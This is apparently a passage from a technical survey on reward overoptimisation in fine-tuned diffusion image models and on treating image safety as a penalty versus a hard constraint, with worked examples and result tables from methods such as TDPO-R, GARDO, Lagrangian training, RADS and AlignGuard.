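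Either way, LoRA scaling is easier to tune, because a developer can try many values of s on one finished model, whereas each strength of KL penalty needed a separate run of 32 GPU-hours in Jena and colleagues' experiments.

### Credit for each step, and a critic that forgets

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to the single reward at the end of denoising. Its method, TDPO-R, trains a small critic network to predict the final reward from each partly denoised image. The signal for each step is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, which is close to an ordinary advantage with a separate baseline for every step. TDPO-R updates the generator after each denoising step.

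The critic can overfit to what it learned early in training. Zhang and colleagues periodically reset some of its neurons by giving them new random weights. Resetting the active neurons reduced overoptimisation, while resetting the dormant ones, which hardly respond to any input, made it worse. Resetting all the neurons also made it worse, but by less. They suggest that dormant neurons limit overfitting. Their experiments give stronger evidence that resetting active neurons helps than that this explanation is correct.

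The TDPO-R experiments measured overoptimisation by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and tracking a second. At the same level of the training reward, TDPO-R's images scored higher on the second reward than those from DDPO or AlignProp. TDPO-R's resets also worked better than a KL penalty when the training reward was the aesthetic score and ImageReward was the check. The aesthetic runs used only 45 prompts, all names of animals. *Explore or Converge?* (2026), which proposes a competing method, shows examples in which TDPO, the version without resets, overfits and loses variety at a similar reward.

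### More judges, or better ones

Training on several rewards at once makes it harder to raise the total score by exploiting an error in one of them, but only if the rewards have different errors. Hong and colleagues also tested T2I-R1, an existing method that combines HPS, the detector, ORM and a model that answers questions about images. Adding ArtifactReward still raised its realism score on the smaller Janus-Pro from 0.49 to 0.56, so the original four rewards had not prevented obvious artifacts.

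Adding rewards can also slow learning. He et al. trained one model on a mix of 80% text-reader reward, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward. It took much longer to learn to render text than a model trained with their own method on a single reward.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that images get worse because every prompt has the same target score. The best achievable score for a plain grey wall may be far below the best for a sunset, so training toward a shared target keeps changing the wall picture after it is as good as it can be. The loss they criticise is a constant target minus the reward. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so it can't do harm by itself. The problem is that this loss keeps falling as the reward rises, which gives training no stopping point.

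One method generates 50 images for each prompt before training and scores them with four reward models. It keeps as targets the images that no other image matches or beats on all four scores. During training, it pairs new images with these targets to minimise the total squared distance between their scores, then trains the model to reduce that distance. The training signal weakens as an image's scores approach those of its target.

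GPT-4o checks images at fixed intervals for early signs of reward hacking. Its assessments matched human experts' judgments in 90.5% of 200 test cases. If it finds signs of hacking, the system drops the responsible reward model and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Once only the two most accurate reward models remain, the targets come from the current generator's images and can keep rising.

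Ba and colleagues tested the parts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often the new image beat the original model's image on all four rewards and how often it lost on all four.

| Training | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum of four rewards | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Prompt-specific targets alone | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Targets and GPT-4o's checks | 14.9% | 4.3% |
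| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Prompt-specific targets alone did worse than the plain sum on both measures, although they did better on the two most accurate rewards. Most of the improvement appeared when the system could also discard inaccurate rewards.

The human study supports this. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the full method to a weighted sum of the four rewards 80% of the time. They preferred it to a model trained only on HP, one of the two most accurate rewards, 61% of the time. Training on HP alone therefore seems to have worked better than combining it with weaker rewards, though the annotators did not compare those two models directly.

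Developers can also change how training uses the reward model. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) smooths the reward model before computing its gradient, so that scores that depend on tiny changes in the image have less influence. Another approach keeps real images in the training. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes DDRL, which adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the real data to the model. Minimising this divergence makes real images more likely under the model, as pretraining does.

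### Penalising only suspicious scores

A KL penalty restrains good changes along with bad ones. GARDO, a method by He et al., applies the penalty to only about 10% of the images in each batch, chosen because their rewards look unreliable.

The method calculates the share of the batch that each image beats on the reward used in training, on an aesthetic score and on ImageReward. Suppose the training reward measures text rendering, and an image beats 95% of the batch on that reward but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its suspicion score is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, or 0.70. The penalty applies to the images with the highest suspicion scores.

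GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the two have moved too far apart. This lets training continue, but it removes any fixed limit on the total distance from the original model.

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Variety is the average difference between images generated from the same prompt, measured by an image-recognition network.

| Training reward and method | Steps | Training reward reached | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
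|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Text 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.2 |
| Text, ordinary KL penalty | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.3 |
| Text, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.6 |
| Text, GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 22.31 | 21.0 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, ordinary KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
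| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached nearly the same training reward as the unpenalised runs with far less damage, but some remained. On GenEval, HPSv3 ended below its starting value, and on text rendering it fell below its starting value as training went on. He and colleagues also report the aesthetic score and ImageReward as held-out measures, but GARDO uses both to help choose which images to penalise, so HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence.

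GARDO's gate depends on disagreement between reward models, so it can't detect a fault that they all miss. In Hong and colleagues' test, the aesthetic model rated the artefact-free image higher only 42% of the time, and ImageReward did so 68% of the time, so GARDO would probably miss many malformed hands.

### Losing variety

Jena and colleagues prove that if a model maximises the average reward without any constraint or penalty, the best solution is to produce only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, or any mixture of images that tie for the highest score. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the proof holds even for a perfect reward model, so it describes a different problem from overoptimisation. A better reward model will not fix it unless the reward depends on the whole set of images.

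FID, the usual statistical distance between sets of images, doesn't separate a loss of variety from a change of style, because it rises in both cases. Jena and colleagues therefore propose a spectral distance. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the method measures the variance, or spread, of a set of images along each of its main directions. If λ is the variance for the original model and λ′ the variance for the trained one, the distance is the sum of (λ − λ′)² over all directions. With variances of 4 and 1 before training and 1 and 1 afterwards, the distance is 9. If training turns every picture into a watercolour but leaves the variances unchanged, the distance is 0. The measure doesn't distinguish useful variety from random clutter, so it should be used with a measure of quality.

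Some attempts to protect variety have failed. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of the reward model's units, but the generator still ended up producing one kind of picture. Jena and colleagues explain that averaging over random versions of a reward model creates another fixed reward model, which has its own highest-scoring image. Clark and colleagues also tried a bonus for differences between images. A large bonus made the images more varied but less attractive and too stylised.

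GARDO multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in its group. If two images both have an advantage of 1 and their distances are 0.3 and 0.1, the more unusual one counts three times as much. Below-average images keep their original advantage, so the model can't gain by making bad images more unusual. On GenEval, adding this rule raised variety from 20.0 to 25.0, above the original model's 21.8, and raised HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27.

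Jena and colleagues change only the sampler. Their method, annealed importance guidance, uses the original model's noise estimate in the first denoising steps and gradually shifts to the trained model's estimate. This keeps the layout and variety of the original model while adding the style of the trained one. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred these images to plain DRaFT's for both variety and quality. The method suits rewards that mostly change style, but it can't do much for object counts or positions because the original model still determines the layout.

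### Does a KL penalty prevent it?

In He and colleagues' table, HPSv3 rose in both penalised runs, which seems to support the penalty. But those runs also reached lower training rewards in the same number of steps, so some of the benefit may come from optimising the reward less, which early stopping would also achieve.

Comparing runs at the same reward is fairer, but the evidence conflicts. *Explicit Critic Guidance* reports that penalised and unpenalised runs show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards, and concludes that the penalty mainly slows hacking down. In Liu and colleagues' *Flow-GRPO* runs, however, image quality fell much further without the penalty at the same GenEval score. *Flow-GRPO* measured quality on separate prompts, while *Explicit Critic Guidance* mostly compared example images, so the claim that the penalty only slows hacking is probably too strong as a general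 rule.

The KL penalty does not always prevent images from getting worse as the score rises, because a large enough error in the reward can outweigh it. Under the shared objective with β = 0.1, if the reward for one of two otherwise equal images is 0.5 too high, the ideal model produces that image about 148 times as often as the other.

The right penalty strength is also hard to predict. Jena et al. got good images from SDXL with a penalty coefficient of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. A strong penalty can block useful learning too. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked them to draw ten. Accuracy was 28% without a penalty, 9% with a strong one and 38% with GARDO.

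### Does a gain on a second reward model rule it out?

Researchers often train on one reward model and present a gain on another as evidence that the improvement is real. This check can miss overoptimisation when the two models make the same mistakes. HPSv2 and PickScore, which are often paired this way, both started from the same version of CLIP.

Clark and colleagues found that training on PickScore also raised the score from a second reward model, HPSv2, from 0.270 to 0.288. Yet they describe the resulting images as overfitted, with less variety and less realism, so a higher score on a second reward model doesn't guarantee better images.

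The answer can also depend on which second model the researcher picks. Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps. The CLIP score rose by 7.3%. The ICT score, from one of their two most accurate reward models, rose by 6.2%, so a paper that reported only ICT would have shown a clear success. However, the HPS score fell by 2.8% and the HP score by 4.4%.

A lower score from the second reward model is a warning, though it may reflect an accepted trade-off, as when ArtifactReward lowered the aesthetic score by making colours more natural. A higher score is more convincing when the second model works differently from the first and has passed a test on the fault in question, as ArtifactReward did for malformed structure. People can catch errors that all the reward models share, but the usual comparison of two single images can't reveal a loss of variety. Jena and colleagues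 instead showed participants nine images from each diffusion model for the same prompt.

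## Safety as a preference and safety as a constraint

When training adds several rewards together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. This is acceptable for colour and sharpness, but it also lets a harmful picture get a high total score if it is attractive enough. A safety constraint prevents this by requiring a separate measure of harm, called the cost, to stay under a stated limit, no matter how much this lowers the reward. Lamba and colleagues sort methods by whether they treat safety as an explicit constraint or as a generic preference, but each category covers two quite different approaches.

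### Four ways to treat harm

Here h is an image's harm score, d is the limit, and λ is the weight that training puts on the score. In the simplest version, h is 1 for an unsafe image and 0 for a safe one, so the average E[h] is the share of unsafe images.

| Treatment | What training aims for | Harm it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken part of general preference | Highest E[r] − β · KL | Whatever raters overlook or like |
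| Penalty in a weighted sum | Highest E[r] − λ · E[h] − β · KL, with λ fixed | Harm that brings enough extra reward, and a remainder of the rest |
| Limit on average cost | Highest E[r] − β · KL with E[h] ≤ d | Harm concentrated on a few prompts |
| Limit on every prompt or image | The same, with E[h] ≤ d for each prompt, or h ≤ d for each image | A small share per prompt, or only what the cost fails to detect |

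Most of the methods described so far treat safety as a preference, so safety depends on who or what supplied the judgements. ImageReward's annotators were instructed to favour harmless images, whereas an object detector does not measure harm.

Recent work aimed at harmful images often uses a penalty. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a small controller that steers a frozen generator away from violent and explicit pictures. The reward for a finished image is

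a · aesthetic score − u · unsafe score + v · match with the prompt

where a, u and v are fixed weights. There is no stated limit on the unsafe score. An increase of 0.1 in that score lowers the reward by as much as a drop of 0.1 · u/a in the aesthetic score, so a prettier image can compensate for a less safe one. The controller also earns a reward at intermediate steps for lowering the predicted unsafe score, minus charges for intervening and for moving away from the original path. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) has no limit either, and instead redirects unsafe prompts towards safe alternatives before computing how well an image matches.

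### Two test cases

Suppose the reference model draws an unsafe image for some prompt 10% of the time, and safe and unsafe images earn the same reward. Training on general preference leaves the rate at 10%, which is a million unsafe images in ten million requests. A penalty of 5 with β = 1 multiplies the probability of unsafe images by e⁻⁵ before renormalising:

0.1 · e⁻⁵ / (0.9 + 0.1 · e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.00075

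Even a perfectly trained model would generate an unsafe image about 0.075% of the time, or about 7,500 times in ten million requests. Reducing that expected number to one would take a penalty of about 13.9, and no finite penalty would reduce it to zero.

The same penalty can also have very different effects. If unsafe images earn 3 more reward because they follow the prompt better, the rate of unsafe images rises from 0.075% to 1.5%. Without that extra reward, increasing β from 1 to 2 raises the rate from 0.075% to 0.9%.

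A limit can be looser than a penalty. Limiting the average rate of unsafe images to 1% permits 100,000 of them in the same ten million requests, about 13 times as many as with the penalty of 5. Only a limit on every image brings the number to zero, and only for harm that the cost function detects.

In the second case, ten out of a thousand requests are for forbidden pictures, and the model draws all ten. The other 990 requests produce nothing unsafe, so 1% of the images are unsafe and the model meets an average limit of 1%. If the 1% limit applied to each prompt separately, the model would exceed it on all ten harmful prompts. The average also depends on the share of harmful requests. If 50 requests in a thousand were harmful, the same model's rate would be 5%.

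A fixed penalty doesn't solve this case either. When a user explicitly requests a forbidden image, the reference model might generate it 99% of the time, and a penalty of 5 lowers that only to 40%.

### How training enforces an average limit

Developers usually know what rate of harm they will accept but not which weight produces it. Lagrangian training finds the weight along the way. It combines the objective and the limit in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

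L = E[r] − β · KL − λ · (E[h] − d)

Training alternates between two updates. The generator's weights change to raise L, which is ordinary training on the reward r − λh with a KL penalty. Then the multiplier λ changes according to how far the current model is from the limit:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured average cost − d))

Here η is a step size. With a limit of 1% and η = 10, a batch with 3% unsafe images raises λ by 0.2, and a batch with 0.4% lowers it by 0.06. The weight on safety therefore grows when the share of unsafe images is above the limit and shrinks when it is below.

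This works less well for strict limits, because a batch contains too few unsafe images to measure the rate. With a limit of 0.01% and batches of 1,000 images, a model exactly at the limit produces no unsafe image in about 90% of batches. The multiplier drifts down through those batches and jumps up in the rest. Checking the finished model also takes many images. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs to check about 30,000 images and find none unsafe. If the limit applies to every prompt separately, the tester needs that many images for each prompt.

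If no model can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing until training ends. In its language-model experiments, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum. The maximum keeps the penalty from overwhelming the reward, but if meeting the limit requires a larger multiplier, the model will still exceed the limit when training ends.

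*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), also on language models, objects that the guarantees for Lagrangian training hold only on average, and that developers can't average the parameters of a large model to benefit from them. Its alternative uses a fixed weight and applies the penalty only while the average cost exceeds the limit:

E[r] − λ · max(0, E[h] − d)

The weight no longer oscillates, but it has to be at least as large as the multiplier that exactly enforces the limit, so developers still need a rough idea of that multiplier.

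### Is a well-chosen penalty the same as a limit?

There is a good argument that the choice between a penalty and an average limit makes no difference, because for every limit some weight gives the same model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, set out the conditions for language models, and the mathematics is the same for images:

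1. The reward and the cost are fixed functions with bounded values.
2. Developers can choose any distribution over images that the reference model can produce. Mixing two distributions mixes their average rewards and costs in the same proportions, and the KL divergence of the mixture is never more than the mixture of the two divergences. This makes the problem convex.
3. At least one available distribution has an average cost strictly below the limit.

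For some multiplier λ*, the best model under the limit is therefore also the best model for the weighted sum. That model gives each image its reference probability times exp((r − λ*h)/β), renormalised. Either its average h equals the limit, or the best model without the limit already meets it and λ* can be zero. In the first test case, a 1% limit corresponds to a penalty of ln 11 ≈ 2.4. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the same equivalence to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one.

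The argument is correct, but a developer who picks a weight in advance has to know λ*. λ* is 2.4 if the reference model produces unsafe images 10% of the time, 4.6 if it produces them half the time, and 5.4 if the rate is 10% but unsafe images get 3 more reward than safe ones. Chittepu and colleagues estimate λ* by sampling prompts and generating several outputs for each with the reference model. Since the average cost never rises as λ increases, they can find λ* by binary search, without any training. They warn that the result may be sensitive to differences between the sampled prompts and those users write.

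The first premise fails if developers update the reward model during training, as ByteDance did for Seedance 1.0. Even with a fixed reward, the generator is far from its optimum for most of training, so the weight needed to hold it at the limit keeps changing. The second premise is only approximately true because a real denoiser can't represent every distribution.

The equivalence still holds, but these problems are reasons to state a limit and let an algorithm find the weight. People outside the development team can also understand and debate a limit such as "at most one unsafe image in a hundred", whereas a weight of 2.4 means nothing without the reward scale, β and the reference model.

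A more serious objection is that the equivalence, as stated, covers only limits on the average. A 1% limit on each prompt generally requires a different weight for each. The prompt with a 10% reference rate needs a weight of 2.4. The explicit request, with a 99% reference rate, needs 9.2 and would still succeed 90% of the time at 2.4. Developers could use 9.2 everywhere, but this would also suppress more of the harmless images that the cost model wrongly flags. No finite weight is enough to enforce a limit of zero on every image.

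Errors in the cost model weaken both penalties and limits. Suppose it misses a tenth of the unsafe images in the first test case, so that 1% of the reference model's images are unsafe but have a cost of zero. After training with a penalty of 5, the measured unsafe rate is 0.07% and the true rate is 1.2%. An absolute ban on images with a positive cost would still leave 1.1% of images unsafe. This calculation assumes that training doesn't exploit the cost model's errors, although training on an imperfect scoring model often does.

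### Limits that averaging cannot satisfy

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the averaging problem safety compensation. Its cost model for language-model responses gives negative numbers to safe responses and positive numbers to unsafe ones. If one response has a cost of −10 and another 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

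Their solution counts only the positive part of each cost, max(h, 0), which gives an average of 2.5 in the example. The positive part is never below zero, so its average is zero only if every response is safe. During training, safe responses affect the model only through their reward, while unsafe responses affect it through (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).

In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer, while training with the positive part reduced the number of unsafe responses. This still does not guarantee that every response is safe, because with a KL penalty, any finite λ leaves unsafe responses some probability. Peng and colleagues aim for safety on nearly all prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses an average limit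 because enforcing a limit on every response would focus training on the worst violation, which the paper describes as brittle.

Developers can guarantee that every image meets a requirement if they can write that requirement as a formula. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) builds linear equations into the denoising process, so every generated sample satisfies them. Ordinary diffusion models rarely satisfied the equations, even though their training data did. Nobody has such a formula for violence or humiliation. The closest practical equivalent is an output filter, which checks each finished image against a classifier's threshold.

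Between an average limit and a limit on every image lies control of the worst cases. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share s of outcomes. It equals the smallest value, over all thresholds m, of

m + E[max(h − m, 0)] / s

In the second test case, the cost averages 1% over all requests, 5% over the worst fifth, and 100% over the worst hundredth. A limit on the average over the worst requests would expose the ten forbidden pictures only if developers choose a small enough share of requests to average over.

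In *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, Liang and Yu (2026) apply this idea to a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5. They search for the best threshold m, then steer the sampler by comparing several candidates at each denoising step. For the prompt "cat", with a reward for images that compress well, the average reward over the worst images rose from −123.4 without steering to −89.7 with ordinary steering and −78.4 with their method. The overall average rose from −73.0 with ordinary steering to −67.1 with their method. With an aesthetic reward, the worst images improved only from 5.52 to 5.53.

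Part of the larger gain may come from stronger steering, because costs above the threshold count 1/s times as much, which is five times for the worst fifth. The method also lowers the CVaR as far as the KL penalty allows but does not set a limit on it.

### Constrained training of diffusion models

Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, reverse the usual problem. Instead of maximising reward with a charge for moving away from the reference model, they look for the model closest to the reference whose average rewards all reach stated minimums. For rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, with minimums b₁, b₂ and so on, the solution is

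p(x) = q(x) · exp(λ₁r₁(x) + λ₂r₂(x) + …) / Z

They prove that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value for diffusion models too, even though the problem is not convex in the network's outputs. The proof considers all possible paths from noise to image, so it applies exactly only if the network can represent them. Training alternates between updating the generator and updating the multipliers. If a reward falls short of its minimum, its multiplier should rise by η times the shortfall. The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which would lower the multiplier instead. *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (2024) earlier used the same alternation with limits on KL divergences.

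Khalafi and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on MPS, a reward model of human preferences, while discouraging oversaturated colours and harsh contrast. With equal weights, training satisfied the colour and contrast terms but lowered MPS. The constrained version came close to the requested 50% improvement. In a second experiment with several preference and aesthetic rewards, equal weights made the model overfit one reward at the expense of HPS, which was harder to raise. The constrained version brought every reward to its required level and stayed closer to the reference model.

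These results show that updating the weights during training works better than leaving them equal, but not that constraints outperform a carefully tuned weighted sum. By Khalafi and colleagues' theory, a weighted sum with the ideal weights would give the same model. The practical benefit of constraints is that developers don't have to search for those weights.

*Steering Away from Memorization* (Karnik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different harm, in which some prompts make a diffusion model reproduce a training image almost exactly. The image may be private or copyrighted. The paper's system, RADS, leaves the generator frozen and trains a small controller that adjusts the prompt's vectors at each denoising step.

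RADS borrows reachability analysis from control engineering, where it identifies the states from which a vehicle will end in a crash. Here a crash is a copied image. The warning sign is an unusually large gap between the noise estimates with and without the prompt, which memorised images tend to produce. At each step, a safety margin is positive if the gap is below a threshold and negative if it is above. A second network learns to predict the smallest margin on the rest of the path:

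Q(now) = min(margin now, Q(next step))

Taking the minimum means that later safe steps in a path can't compensate for a dangerous one. The controller earns a reward for matching the prompt, but the average of Q must not fall below a set limit. If it does, a multiplier rises and puts more weight on safety. Because the average covers states from different paths stored during training, safe paths can still compensate for dangerous ones.

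Karnik and colleagues trained the controller on 430 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy training images. The table gives the similarity between generated images and the training images they might copy.

| Version | Similarity to training images |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.636 |
| Compressing and restoring the prompt's vectors, with no steering | 0.572 |
| Controller without the safety constraint | 0.500 |
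| Full RADS | 0.230 |

The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 0.313 to 0.291. Some of that drop is probably harmless, since a copied training image tends to match its own caption well. On 3,000 prompts from another collection, RADS had the lowest similarity to training images of the methods tested, at about 0.145, but lost some quality and prompt fidelity compared with the gentler methods. On 1,000 ordinary captions, the CLIP score barely changed, from 0.312 to 0.308.

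Removing the constraint more than doubled the similarity, so the constraint clearly matters. However, none of the four ablations used a fixed penalty in place of the changing multiplier, so the study doesn't show how much the constrained formulation itself adds. The limit applies to a proxy, and Karnik and colleagues state that avoiding this warning sign does not guarantee avoiding a copy. Similarity fell a long way but not to zero. Training the controller took about 15 hours on one A100 GPU, and each new generator needs its own controller.

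Very little of this work on constraining diffusion models deals with violent, sexual or hateful images. Khalafi and colleagues' experiments cover appearance and the mixing of concepts, Liang and Yu's cover file size and aesthetics, and RADS addresses copying. The explicit limits on harmfulness come from work on language models. Methods that target harmful images mostly use penalties, steered rewards, preference pairs chosen for safety (as in AlignGuard) or concept erasure. The case for explicit limits on harmfulness in image models therefore rests mainly on theory and on results from other tasks.

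### Several goals at once

Safety is one of several goals that may conflict, and Lamba and colleagues list multi-objective alignment as an open problem. The standard terms for describing such trade-offs come from economics. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the results that nothing else dominates form the Pareto front. A developer can improve a model that is below the front without making any measure worse, but once the model reaches the front, any gain on one measure requires a loss on another.

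The CLIP-only training run by Ba and colleagues shows this change. After 200 steps, CLIP had risen by 3.4%, while HPS and HP had fallen by less than 0.1%. Nearly all of the decline in HPS and HP came in the next 200 steps, as CLIP rose further. Improving every measure at once is also much harder when there are more of them. Their full method beat the original model on both of the two most accurate reward models for 48% of images, but on all four for only 17%.

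A weighted sum with positive weights always has its optimum on the Pareto front, and changing the weights moves the optimum along it. For averages over many images, this can reach essentially every trade-off. For individual images, it can't. Suppose a prompt allows three pictures, and the KL penalty is too small to matter:

| Picture | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Striking but harmful | 1.0 | 1.0 |
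| Safe but dull | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The compromise is never the best choice, whatever weight is put on the cost. Below a weight of 1 the harmful picture scores highest, and above it the dull one does. Limiting the average cost to 0.6 doesn't favour the compromise either, because drawing the harmful picture 60% of the time and the dull one 40% of the time meets the limit with an average quality of 0.6. Only a limit of 0.6 on each image's cost selects the compromise. A developer who cares about the worst picture therefore can't get the right result by tuning the weight between average quality and average cost.

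Weights are easier to change when they are kept outside the generator. Chittepu and colleagues apply theirs when choosing among several finished responses, so a new safety limit requires only a new calibration. The same approach would work for images, though the best of a few candidates may still be unsafe.

Developers can also train one model per goal and merge them. Khalafi and colleagues did this with LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on a different reward. The merged distribution is proportional to a weighted product:

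p(x) ∝ q₁(x)^w₁ · q₂(x)^w₂ · …

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, some rewards fell by up to 30% compared with the model trained on that reward alone. Choosing the weights to minimise the largest KL divergence from any of the original models gave higher rewards across the board. The gain was smaller when they merged the distributions for two prompts, such as "a pineapple" and "a volcano". The CLIP score for the less well-represented prompt was 22.7 with equal weights and 22.9 with the chosen ones. Sampling from the true product takes too much computation for images, so these experiments used an approximation.

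Merging can also dilute safety. If one model draws an unsafe image 10% of the time and a safety-trained model does so 0.01% of the time, their equally weighted product does so about 0.33% of the time. That is about 30 times less often than the first model but 33 times more often than the second, so the merged model may break a strict limit that the safety-trained model met.

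## What safety training achieves and what it costs

Developers have five main ways to train an image model not to produce harmful pictures. They can erase a concept from its weights, redirect its text encoder, train it on pairs of safe and unsafe images, correct only the harmful region of each picture, or reward safety through online reinforcement learning. All five make harmful images less likely, but none sets a limit on how many the model can still produce.

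### Erasing a concept

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes ESD, an early method of concept erasure. Suppose a developer wants to remove nudity. A frozen copy of the original model estimates the noise in an image with the prompt "nudity" and again with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates shows how the word changes the picture. Training then teaches the new model to respond to the word with a change in the opposite direction:

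target = e(∅) − η · (e(c) − e(∅))

Here e(c) is the estimate with the word, e(∅) is the estimate without it, and η sets the strength. The developer needs to supply only the word. Newer methods can be fast. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) removed 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one GPU.

Erasing exactly one concept is hard. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, found that models struggled to draw a motorbike after "bicycle" was erased. Erasure can also miss part of its target. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that models still drew bear-like objects after researchers erased "teddy bear" and related concepts all at once, and that erasing them one after another worked better.

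### Redirecting the text encoder

Other methods leave the denoiser unchanged and retrain the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors called embeddings. DES (2025), for example, moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards safe targets and the embedding of "nudity" towards a neutral vector. It also keeps the embeddings of harmless prompts close to their original positions. The denoiser can still draw explicit images, but unsafe prompts no longer produce the embeddings that lead to them.

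### One expert for each kind of harm

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies Diffusion-DPO to safety. A language model writes prompts for 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, including hate, violence and self-harm, then rewrites each prompt without the harmful element. The image model generates a picture from each version, producing a safe and an unsafe picture with similar content.

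The model is trained to favor the safe image for both the unsafe prompt and the safe prompt. The second comparison keeps it from learning to ignore prompts in general. When the team left that comparison out, the share of unsafe images on its own test prompts rose from 7% to 16%, and images matched ordinary captions less well. The team also tried to imitate a language model's refusal by training the model to favor a black image for unsafe prompts, but 21% of the images were still unsafe.

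The method trains a separate LoRA, or expert, for each of the seven categories and then merges them. It runs 100 unsafe prompts through every expert, and for each unit of the network it copies the expert that had the strongest response at that unit for the most prompts. The merged LoRA left 7% of images unsafe, compared with 16% for a single LoRA trained on all categories. The hate expert reduced sexual images more than the sexual expert did, so the experts were less specialised than their names suggest.

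On I2P, a public set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, AlignGuard lowered the share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 36% to 11%. Existing erasure methods made the models collapse when used to remove all 723 concepts that AlignGuard targets.

### Changing only the flagged region

Some harmful images come from harmless prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for instance, may answer "A statue of a mermaid" with a nude torso. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, try to correct such pictures without changing the rest of the scene. The original model and the model in training start from the same noise. A classifier for explicit content scores the images, and its gradients show which pixels in the original image raised the score. Those pixels form a mask M, which is 1 in the problem region and 0 elsewhere. Training maximises

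reward − β · ‖(1 − M) · (original image − new image)‖

so the model pays for any change outside the mask. It needs the mask only during training.

Eleven people compared the results with the original images for each of 100 prompts, all of which had produced oversexualised pictures.

| Method | Safer | Less safe | Worse match to the prompt or more artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |
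| DRaFT, with the same reward but no mask | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the sampler | 63% | 8% | 41% |

The mask halved the side effects, though a quarter of the pictures still got worse in some other way. The method suits nudity and blood, which occupy part of an image, but helps little when the harm lies in the meaning of the whole scene, as with a demeaning stereotype.

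The next table compares the approaches by who judges, what form the judgement takes and how training limits damage to outputs for other prompts. It includes SafeDiffusion-R1, which uses online reinforcement learning.

| Approach | Who or what judges | Form of the judgement | Protection for other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure (ESD) | The developer, who names the concept | A target for the noise estimate | None in the basic loss |
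| Text encoder (DES) | Whoever labelled the prompts safe or unsafe | A target for each embedding | Harmless prompts stay near their old embeddings |
| AlignGuard | A language model, which writes both prompts | Preference pairs, collected offline | Safe prompts in training |
| Focus-N-Fix | A classifier | A score and a mask, on fresh images | A charge for changes outside the mask |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | A preference model and a few phrases | A score, on fresh images | Ordinary prompts in training, KL penalty |

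All of these methods treat safety as a target, a preference or a term with a fixed weight, rather than as a hard limit.

### A reward for the safe version of the scene

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) takes its reward from HPSv2, which turns prompts and images into vectors of length 1 and scores how well they match by their dot product. It computes a safety direction v by averaging the vectors of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", subtracting the average for three sexually explicit phrases, and scaling the result to length 1. A prompt counts as unsafe if the dot product of its vector with v is negative.

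For an ordinary prompt, the reward is the usual match between image and prompt. For an unsafe prompt, the team adds 0.5 · v to the prompt's vector and rescales it before computing the match. The generator still receives the original prompt. Written out, the changed reward is

(image · prompt + 0.5 · image · v) / constant

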